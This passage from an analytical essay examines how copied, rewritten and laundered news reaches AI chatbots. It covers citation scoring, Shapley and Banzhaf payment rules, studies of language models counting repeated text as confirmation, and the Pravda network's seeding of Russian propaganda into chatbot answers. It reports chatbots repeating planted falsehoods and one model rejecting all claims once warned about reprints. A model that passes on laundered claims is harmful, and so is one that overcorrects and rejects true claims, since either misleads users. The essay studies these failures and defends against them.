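Suppose the resident who asked about the pool doubts the chatbot's figure and follows the link. The portal's page also gives the cost as $2.4 million, so the figure seems correct. The chatbot has cited and reported the page accurately, but the cost is wrong. Checking a link helps readers catch figures that a model has invented, but not errors that the publisher has corrected somewhere else.

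The resident sees no warning on the portal's page, because the newspaper's correction changes only the newspaper's own pages. A contract can require the portal to update its copy, but the newspaper has no contract with the scraper and may not know that the rewrite exists.

Deletions are even harder for a reader to discover than corrections. A later search might find a corrected page with its different figure, but if the original was deleted, the copy may be the only version left, with nothing to contradict it or to show that the author withdrew the original.

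This issue came up in the Reddit ruling, where the judge found that letting users delete their posts helps them speak openly about subjects such as addiction, fertility and mental health. Loeb & Loeb report that he paid particular attention to how scraping sidesteps these deletions, as part of the harm to Reddit's reputation. Someone who posts advice about a medication and later deletes it as mistaken can't remove it from a scraper's database. A chatbot that draws on the database could keep repeating the advice, and a person who follows it would not know that its author had withdrawn it. The ruling concerns what Reddit plausibly alleged and doesn't establish that this happened with any particular post.

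### Scoring against one correct page

In the second Tow Center test, an answer was fully correct only if it had the right article, publisher and URL. An answer that linked to Yahoo's reprint of a USA Today article could not be fully correct, even if the text was identical. This standard is sensible for measuring who gets the credit, but poor for measuring whether readers get a page that supports the answer, since an identical reprint also supports it.

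Tests of retrieval systems often designate one location as "gold", the correct place to find a fact, and treat others as wrong. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much this distorts the results. The copies in their study are facts repeated within a long document, such as a chart value that also appears in the text. The answer to one question is the highest share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold location is a chart on page 7 that gives 92 percent, but the same number also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

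The researchers examined 420 questions from two benchmarks, MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG. For each fact, they collected every location that establishes it on its own, with the same value for the same person or thing. In their main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5 percent of the questions had such a copy outside the gold location, compared with 28 percent in MMDocRAG. The language model Claude did the labelling, and two people who checked 60 of the questions found copies it had missed. This suggests that the true share is closer to a third in both benchmarks.

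A retriever that returns page 34 for the mudslinging question gets no credit, although the page contains the answer. On 46 questions whose answer also appeared on another page, the word-matching method BM25 ranked a page labeled as correct first 19.6 percent of the time, and its score rose to 43.5 percent when any page containing the fact counted. The score of ColQwen2, which searches images of pages, rose from 43.5 to 56.5 percent. Across all 208 questions tested, most of which had no such copy, the scores rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

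Citation scores also changed because MMDocRAG often lists several gold passages that repeat one another. A model that cites one sufficient passage loses marks for leaving out the rest. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems, giving credit for equivalent passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, which cited about five passages per question, fell from 9th and 10th place to 19th and 21st. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the benchmark rose from 20th to 4th. GPT-4.1 stayed first. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11 percent of pairs changed order.

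This correction suits a single report, where the chart and the sentence have the same author, so it doesn't matter which is credited. On the web, the same rule would count DMS Retail's copy as equal to the New York Times article. The score would correctly show that the page supports the answer, but not that the link went to a plagiarist. A test of news citations therefore needs one score for whether the cited page supports the answer and another for whether the page belongs to the publisher that did the reporting.

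### Removing one document at a time

Companies that share revenue with publishers, as Perplexity does, need a way to measure how much each document contributed to an answer. One obvious method is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. Let *N* be the set of retrieved documents and *v*(*S*) the value of an answer based on a subset *S*. The leave-one-out credit of document *i* is

*LOO*(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* \ {*i*})

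Suppose an article and four copies of it all contain the fact needed for the answer. Let *v*(*S*) = 1 if *S* contains at least one of these versions and 0 otherwise. With all five versions, *v* is 1. Removing the original leaves four copies, so *v* is still 1 and the original's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives each copy zero, so none of the five documents receives credit, even though together they determine the whole answer.

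Yuan and colleagues observed this effect in four language models. They gave each model six pages that included a gold location and a copy, then covered parts of the pages. When they covered only the gold location, 76 to 94 percent of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they covered every known location of the fact, 20 to 53 percent stayed correct, some of them because the value was still visible in a figure or a logo. The experiment used only 25 to 32 initially correct answers per model, but the gap was large for all four.

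Covering all the copies at once solves part of the problem, because it tests whether the answer depends on the fact. The researchers also built a detector that finds the copies automatically, and covering what it found closed 78 percent of the gap in three of the models. But neither method shows which copy the model used. If the newspaper's page and the portal's page both give the cost of the pool repairs, removing one or both can't show which supplied the figure.

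### Shapley values and the reward for copying

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the zeros by considering every order in which the documents could arrive. Each document receives the value it adds on arrival, averaged over all the orders. For *n* documents, the formula is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every subset *S* that doesn't contain *i*.

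In the example, a version adds value only if it arrives before all the others, when *S* is still empty. The formula then gives each of the five versions 0! × 4!/5! = 24/120 = 1/5. If one publisher owns the four copies, it receives 80 cents of every dollar, and the newspaper that did the reporting receives 20. Before the copying, the newspaper would have received the whole dollar.

A similar split appears in practice. ContextCite estimates each passage's contribution by repeatedly removing random parts of the input. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to facts with copies, the gold passage received about a third of the score it would have had without them. All the copies together received about as much as a single passage with no copies.

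A payment rule is replication-robust if a publisher can't earn more by adding copies of a document it already has. The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, meets this condition here. It averages the value that a document adds over all subsets of the others, giving each subset equal weight. With *k* copies besides the original, a version adds value only in the one subset that contains no other version, so it receives 1/2^*k*. The table compares the two rules when a second publisher owns all the copies:

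| Number of copies | Shapley, original | Shapley, all copies | Banzhaf, original | Banzhaf, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | – | $1.00 | – |
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.33 | $0.67 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 4 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.06 | $0.25 |

Under the Banzhaf rule, a publisher gains nothing by duplicating its own article. But someone who copies another publisher's article still gets 50 cents for the first copy, and gains nothing more from further copies. The newspaper gets 6 cents when there are four copies, even less than under the Shapley rule.

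The Banzhaf payments for five versions add up to 31 cents. If the company has promised to pay out a full dollar, it has to scale them up, and each version gets 20 cents again. Any rule that treats identical documents equally and pays out the whole amount must give each of *m* identical versions 1/*m* of it. To keep copies from reducing the original's payment, the rule therefore has to use information that isn't in the text, such as who owns it.

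One such rule groups the copies first, calculates the value of each group, and pays the group's share to the owner of the original. If the owner has licensed a copy to a portal, their contract can determine how they split the money. With the original and its four copies in one group, the newspaper receives the full dollar.

The rule also pays more for independent reporting. Suppose the next town's reporter finds the same figure through her own work. The plain Shapley value gives each of the six pages a sixth, so the publisher of the copies still gets 67 cents and the two newspapers get 17 cents each. With grouping, each newspaper gets 50 cents.

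Grouping makes it more important to detect copies, however. If one of the four copies is a rewrite that the detector misses, it forms its own group and earns 50 cents, compared with 20 under the plain Shapley rule. Machine rewrites evade word-overlap tests, and invented details weaken the test on names and numbers, so a payment system that relied on either test would give copyists a reason to rewrite what they take and add a few false facts.

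## When repetition is taken for confirmation

A language model that counts copies as independent sources can make one reporter's error look like the majority view, but one that ignores agreement altogether loses the benefit of real confirmation. In some experiments published in 2026, a few copies changed most of a model's answers, while in others they changed almost none.

### What a repeated report should be worth

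Independent reports multiply a reader's odds and pure copies leave them unchanged, so the error from confusing the two grows with every page. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10 percent, that the repairs will cost $2.4 million, and each independent report multiplies those odds by four. After *n* such reports, the odds are

odds = (1/9) × 4^*n*

One report gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. Three independent reports give 64 to 9, or 0.88. Three copies of one report leave the probability at 0.31, so a reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports is almost three times as confident as they should be. With ten copies, the same mistake would raise the probability above 0.9999.

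Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds a variant in which the man buys two different newspapers that both rely on one wire report. Two newspapers are slightly better evidence than two copies of one, perhaps because two editors had a chance to reject the story, but they are still weaker evidence than two separate investigations.

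For reports that estimate a number, a formula covers the cases in between. Suppose *n* reports have errors of the same variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The average of the reports then has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent reports has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

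Ten reports with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 10/9.1, or 1.1, independent ones. Adding more reports barely increases this number, *m*, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.11 here. If we use 1.1 as a rough exponent in the pool example, ten such reports raise the probability to only 0.34.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no claims. When each report is right 65 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.3, Shao and colleagues calculate that three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

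The value of *r* isn't written on the pages. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right in every case if it uses only what the reports claim and how accurate such reports usually are. When three pages give $2.4 million, the correct probability for that figure is 0.31 if the pages are copies and 0.88 if they are independent, but such a rule has to return the same number in both cases. Real pages offer more clues, such as shared wording and credit lines, though rewriting removes many of them.

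### More sources or just more text?

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models respond to the number of sources or to the amount of repeated text. It used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

Each of the 7,440 test items consisted of two tables about an invented subject, such as a person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, people with ordinary names and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a real newspaper. Because models often favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers tested every pair in both orders.

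Their preference metric is the change in the probability of answer *A* when the source names are added:

*SP* = *P*(*A* | tables with sources) − *P*(*A* | tables without sources)

For example, if a model gives *A* a probability of 50 percent when no sources are named, and 62 percent when *A* is attributed to a government agency and the other answer to a newspaper, *SP* is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50 percent removes any preference for the answer itself.

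Every model preferred a named source to none. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, with no clear order between named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency, the most preferred source, against social media users in three ways. The last column shows how far the preference moved, on average, from its value with one user and one table on each side.

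| Evidence against the government table | Users | Copies of the table | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

Adding a second user without repeating the table made little difference, and the models still preferred the government's answer. When the same user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the user's answer, although there was no new source. Most of the apparent majority effect in the first row therefore comes from repeated text. A careful reader would barely change their mind in any of the three cases, since nothing suggests that the second user gathered any information.

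Repetition mattered more than having a source. The systems usually chose a table that appeared twice without a source over one that appeared once with a named source.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions shifted preferences slightly back towards the government agency, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order.

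#### Training a model to ignore repeats

Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the student, to imitate the unchanged model, the teacher. The teacher always saw each table once (*U*), while the student saw the same tables both without repetition and with one of them repeated (*R*). Training minimised the loss

*L* = 0.2 · *D*(teacher on *U*, student on *U*) + 0.8 · *D*(teacher on *U*, student on *R*)

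where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's source preferences. The second penalises the student if a repeated table changes its answer.

The training used only newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government agency was compared with a table that had no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. When the agency was compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

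Gemma-3-4B was one of the smallest models in the study and the only one to receive this training. The experiment also included no separately gathered reports, so it can't show whether the trained model would still respond to real confirmation. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the repeated table would also have worked in such a simple setting, but copies on the web are rarely identical.

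### From one report to ten

In November 2026, Metales and colleagues tested the effect of copies when nothing contradicts them. They had four language models judge whether claims were true. The claims included 80 lies about invented people, for example about where someone was born, and the reports came from invented outlets. The table gives the share of these lies that each model accepted.

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
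|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
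| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

The judges had no way to recognise these lies. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, and accepted almost no claims when they had no report. Accepting one uncontradicted report is not necessarily a mistake, so the effect of repeating it is more telling. When the report appeared three times instead of once, phi4 changed its verdict to "true" on 55 of the 80 lies and never changed in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to change, since it already accepted 93 percent after one report. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

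Forcing a choice between true and false did not cause the effect. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it labeled 33 percent of the lies true after one report and 96 percent after three copies.

#### The fall at ten copies

Adding copies sometimes made a lie less convincing. When the number of copies rose from three to ten, acceptance fell from 90 to 50 percent for phi4 and from 71 to 44 percent for Llama 3.2. A longer prompt doesn't explain the fall for phi4, whose acceptance was 93 percent when three copies appeared among seven reports on other subjects. It may explain part of the fall for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance dropped to 40 percent in the same test.

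Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict and were counted as not accepted. Leaving them out raises its acceptance at ten copies to 61 percent, still well below 90 percent. Metales and colleagues don't identify the cause. Ten identical texts in a row may be unusual enough to make these two models answer differently, but neither Gemini model showed such a drop.

#### Different outlets and different words

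Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71 percent when they came from three. Phi4 accepted 62 and 90 percent, so it responded both to repeated text and to the number of outlets. These results seem to conflict with those of Schuster and colleagues, who found that adding a source mattered far less than adding a copy. Both studies tested the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, so the difference probably comes from the task. In one study the model chose between two answers, and in the other it judged whether a single claim was true.

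Acceptance of three identical texts fell to 55 percent for phi4 and 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro when Reuters, AP and BBC News replaced the invented outlets. Three competing newsrooms would rarely publish the same words, so a careful reader might also be suspicious.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every lie when the three reports used different words, but only 76 percent of them when the reports were identical. Giving more weight to different wording makes sense if it comes from different reporters. But three machine rewrites of one article also use different words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would treat them as stronger evidence than plain copies.

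#### What happened when the judge knew about the copying

The researchers also told the judges that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The answers from Llama 3.2 and phi4 did not change significantly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76 percent of the lies to accepting none.

With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected too many claims. Three reprints of one story provide about as much evidence as one report. The model accepted 64 percent of the lies after one report, so if it had counted sources consistently, it would have accepted a similar share after three reprints. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story instead of using it to count sources. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is easier to defend than rejecting them all.

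Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note even when the reports were worded differently, accepting only 36 percent of the lies instead of all of them. A note that falsely described three copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any judge. Labeling search results as reprints could therefore keep this model from repeating a lie, but it could also keep the model from reporting a true story that came from one newspaper and appeared on three sites.

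### Experiments in which copies did little

In the August 2026 experiment by Ross and colleagues, repeating a document barely changed accuracy. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters answered 72.6 percent of questions correctly when given one document about an invented event, 72.1 percent with five exact copies, and 71.6 percent with five paraphrases. Across the four models tested, exact copies made a significant difference in only a few cases. The largest was a gain of 3.7 percentage points for the smallest model.

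Jain and Vedam (April 2026) found a similar result in *CUE-R*, using questions about the real world. They gave a model five passages for each question, then duplicated one that the model had used or that contained supporting facts. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5 percent of 200 questions correctly both before and after the duplication. Deleting the passage instead lowered the score to 28.5 percent, so the model did depend on it. GPT-5.2's score on 100 questions went from 69 to 67 percent after duplication, a difference well within chance.

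The duplicate still had small effects on which passages the models reported using and sometimes on their stated confidence. In one case, Qwen-3 8B gave the same correct answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. A test that checks only the answer would miss this, as would a reader who sees no confidence score.

### When does repetition matter?

The experiments in which copies had little effect gave models no competing answers. Ross and colleagues told the models to answer from documents that all supported the same answer, so a second copy of a page the model could already read was little help in finding the fact. Schuster and colleagues instead gave the models two incompatible answers and no other way to choose between them, so repetition could act as a tiebreaker.

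Repetition can persuade a model even when no source contradicts the claim, since the lies in the judge experiment had no opposing report. The judge still had to decide whether to accept a claim, which Ross and colleagues did not ask of their models. Both studies used invented subjects, so a model's ignorance of a subject is not enough by itself to make repetition persuasive.

Prior knowledge of the subject reduces the effect. When a lie contradicted a well-known fact, phi4 accepted it 7 percent of the time without a report and 24 percent with three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it 6 and 16 percent of the time. But the models also resisted true updates. With three copies of a report that a known fact had changed, phi4 accepted 20 percent of the updates and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11 percent. A model that learned an old figure in training may therefore resist a correction as much as it resists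 a lie.

Prior knowledge may also protect a model less than it should. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give to their own initial answer after outside evidence arrives. In simplified form, their model is

final odds = (initial odds)^*w* × strength of the evidence

A reader who follows Bayes' rule has *w* = 1. In an arithmetic test, all nine models that Kawada and Kellis measured had a *w* between 0.20 and 0.65. With *w* = 0.4, initial odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 2.4, and a single report with a strength of 4 then raises the probability to 0.62, rather than the 0.31 that Bayes' rule gives. This could help explain why some judges accept a claim after one report. Kawada and Kellis also found that pieces of evidence presented in sequence moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects, so the models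 did not treat every message as fully new.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked models controversial questions and then gave them documents that opposed their initial answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B reversed its answer in 67.6 percent of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 76.5 percent when they were paraphrases of a single document. With only one or two documents, however, distinct evidence was more effective, so repetition seems to have become persuasive only as the number of documents grew.

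Copies are dangerous when a chatbot answers the resident's question about the pool, because a language model is unlikely to know the cost of repairs in a small town and has to depend on retrieved pages that may disagree. If those pages include the newspaper's correction, three copies of the old figure could outweigh it. The number of copies hardly matters if the correction is missing, because a single page with the old figure would also lead the chatbot to answer $2.4 million.

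### What newer models do with shared origins

Much of this evidence comes from old or small models. Schuster and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Ross and colleagues used none with more than 12 billion parameters. The most capable judge in the November experiment was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Two studies from late 2026 test newer models and report better, though uneven, results.

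Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 problems with exact solutions. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that issued three reports each. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right, and the errors within a source had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt stated all of this, so a program could calculate the correct probability and compare it with the model's answer.

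Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. When the correlation was 1, meaning a source's three reports were pure copies, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. With a single source and even starting odds, that weight would turn a correct probability of 0.65 into 0.86. The open-weight models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B gave the copies weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability.

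Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off, so the gap may reflect calculation before answering as much as the strength of the model. A chatbot set up to answer quickly to save money could still count copies as confirmation, even if a slower version from the same company does not.

Telling a model to use only the earliest report from each source helped when the reports were copies, cutting Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. But when the reports had the same source label and independent errors, the instruction raised the error of Opus and Sol from almost nothing to 0.044, because both models followed it and discarded good evidence. Suppose three reporters at one news agency check a claim separately, and each is right 65 percent of the time. If the claim starts at even odds and all three support it, its probability should rise to 0.86,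 but counting the agency once raises it only to 0.65.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, described where reports came from in words instead of giving correlations. Their 500 invented scenarios include cases in which two speakers pass on either the same observation or two separate ones. Replacing the shared observation with separate ones changed how often GPT-5.4 chose a given answer by 75 percentage points, compared with 58.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. Repeating one report changed how often Qwen3.5-27B chose the answer by 2 points, and having a second speaker give the same report changed it by 5.7. Both effects are much smaller than those Schuster and colleagues found, though the tasks differ.

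The effect of independence varied across tasks. In another set of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' independence, past accuracy and quality of evidence. Independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. In a separate test, GPT-6 Sol switched its answer every time the researchers swapped the two sources' track records. It may rely so heavily on past accuracy that independence seldom affects its choice when both are available. The scenarios have no correct answer, so a larger effect is not always better, but an effect near zero means that a separate observation had almost no influence on the model's choice.

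In medical research, several papers often report on the same clinical trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link such papers and treat them as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found that models could recognise papers from the same trial and still give them too much weight when checking a claim. Asking a chatbot whether two articles share a source is therefore not a reliable test of how it will weigh them.

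Shao and colleagues also replaced the exact correlation with one of four verbal levels of dependence. Opus then matched the full-information probability on 319 of 998 problems and Sol on 435, whereas both had matched it on all 998 when given the exact correlation. Some loss was unavoidable without the numbers, and Opus's errors were not necessarily large. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, it gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70.

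Even this version gave the models a list of which reports shared a source. A chatbot that retrieves the pool story gets no such list, and the rewrite has no credit line identifying its source. A model that weighs dependent reports perfectly would still have to work out the connection or get it from the search system. The search system could also remove the copies before the model reads them.

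## Source laundering, or hiding where a claim came from

In the pool story, a scraper removes the newspaper's credit line to attract visitors, or a rewriting program drops it. Other publishers remove or replace a source's name because readers would trust the claim less if they knew who made it. Suppose a building company wants the contract for a new pool, so it writes that the old one is unsafe and places the claim on a site that looks like a local newspaper. A chatbot that finds the claim there will credit the site, and the resident won't learn that the builder wrote it.

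Source laundering means passing a claim through intermediaries that hide its origin or attach a more credible name to it. The claim starts with a source that an informed reader would discount, such as a company with something to sell or a government at war. At least one intermediary republishes it, and the attribution disappears or changes along the way. As a result, the claim gains credibility or reaches people it would otherwise have missed.

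Laundering can make a claim more credible without adding evidence. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pool is unsafe. The builder would call it unsafe whether it was or not, so the builder's word should not change that estimate. If the same sentence seems to come from a reporter who is three times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the estimate rises to 43 percent.

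Intention isn't part of the definition, because outsiders can often see where a text went but seldom why. Leaving it out makes laundering harder to separate from several ordinary practices:

| Practice | Why it usually isn't laundering | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Syndication | The copy names its source, and readers have no reason to discount it | A newspaper prints a company's press release as news, without a label |
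| Plagiarism | Readers would have trusted the hidden author, as with the New York Times article on DMS Retail | A scraper drops a state broadcaster's name, only to fill a page with adverts |
| Aggregation | The site names the outlet beside each item | A site with a local-sounding name credits a state broadcaster in small type at the foot of the page |
| Circular citation | Two pages cite each other by mistake, and neither hides an interested party | A company cites its own website in an encyclopedia, then cites the encyclopedia |
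| Ordinary repetition | The person repeating the claim says where it came from | A forum bans links to an outlet, so a user pastes in the article's text without naming the outlet |

The press release, the scraped article, the company's encyclopedia entry and the pasted text all meet the definition if they win the claim more trust or more readers, even if the newspaper's editor was only in a hurry. The aggregator is harder to classify because its page can disclose a claim's origin to human readers and still launder the claim for a chatbot. Someone who reads to the foot of the page finds the credit, but if the credit and the claim end up in different passages, a language model receives the claim with only the local-sounding name attached.

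### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically translate and republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in 2024 and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In March 2026 the network's five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The EU has banned several of these outlets, and it sanctioned TigerWeb in 2025, but the network's sites remain easy to open in the EU.

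A story from 3 February 2026 shows how the network multiplies one report. Twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels claimed that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They cited a short article on the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concludes that it probably never took place. If a search returned all 29 copies, they would all trace back to this one article on a Belgian site.

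Other websites add to the network's credibility by linking to it. In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, identified 919 outside sites that had linked to Pravda articles in the year to July 2025. Its analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. They found that 81 percent of the pages, including ones from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, treated the Pravda article as credible, while 3 percent explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. Some of these links may support accurate statements, such as a translated quotation, since ISD did not check whether the cited facts were wrong. But search engines can count any link as a sign of trust, even one on a page that refutes the article.

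Wikipedia is another route for source laundering. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites. These citations let material from banned outlets appear in the encyclopedia's footnotes.

### Three audits of chatbots in 2025

The most widely cited figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33.55 percent of the time. NewsGuard's analysts asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither.

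Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a false story on a Pravda site. So at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. The claims also circulated outside the network, so the audit can't show how many answers would have been right without the network.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Four did both, using the link to support the claim.

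Five of the questions used claims from NewsGuard's audit. Another five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had already refuted.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
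| NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Results varied widely between chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, which was more than a quarter of all its answers, and Grok-2 gave the other six. Gemini never linked to Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so counting links to a network is a poor way to find out which chatbot repeats the network's claims.

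*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a broader test by ISD in October 2025, which collected 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Many of the other sources were openly Russian, such as RT and Sputnik. A chatbot that cites RT by name may spread propaganda, but it doesn't hide where the claim came from.

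One ISD case does fit the definition. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English RT article that azerbaycan.com, an Azerbaijani site, had reposted. The article appeared under that site's name, alongside verified sources.

#### Why the rates differ

NewsGuard's 33 percent and Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent partly measure different things. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if it confirmed the claim. The gap is much smaller when all three audits are compared on links to Pravda sites:

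| Audit | Main measure | Result | Answers with Pravda links |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeats a false claim, even with a caveat | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Confirms a false claim | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cites any Russian state-attributed source | 18% | Under 1% |

The wording of the question matters too. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Alyukov and colleagues asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The first wording takes the ban for granted, so a chatbot has to reject the question to give a correct answer. (Ukraine's president never banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available there.)

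ISD reported its results by type of question, which makes this effect easy to measure. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources for 11 percent of neutral questions, 18 percent of biased ones and 24 percent of those that demanded support for a fixed opinion. If the three types make up shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ of a test, the overall rate is

rate = 11*w*₁ + 18*w*₂ + 24*w*₃

ISD's figure of 18 percent gives equal weight to neutral questions, biased questions and the most slanted kind. If 90 percent of real users asked neutral questions, 8 percent asked biased ones and 2 percent asked the most slanted kind, the figure would be 12 percent. A researcher could get any figure from 11 to 24 percent from the same chatbots by changing the mix of questions. None of the three audits used a sample of questions that people had really asked, so their results don't show how often ordinary users see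 such sources.

### Newer measurements

The rates published in 2026 vary even more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 percent of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). This category is much broader than laundered Russian text because it includes openly named state media. In September, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave EU users access to material from banned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

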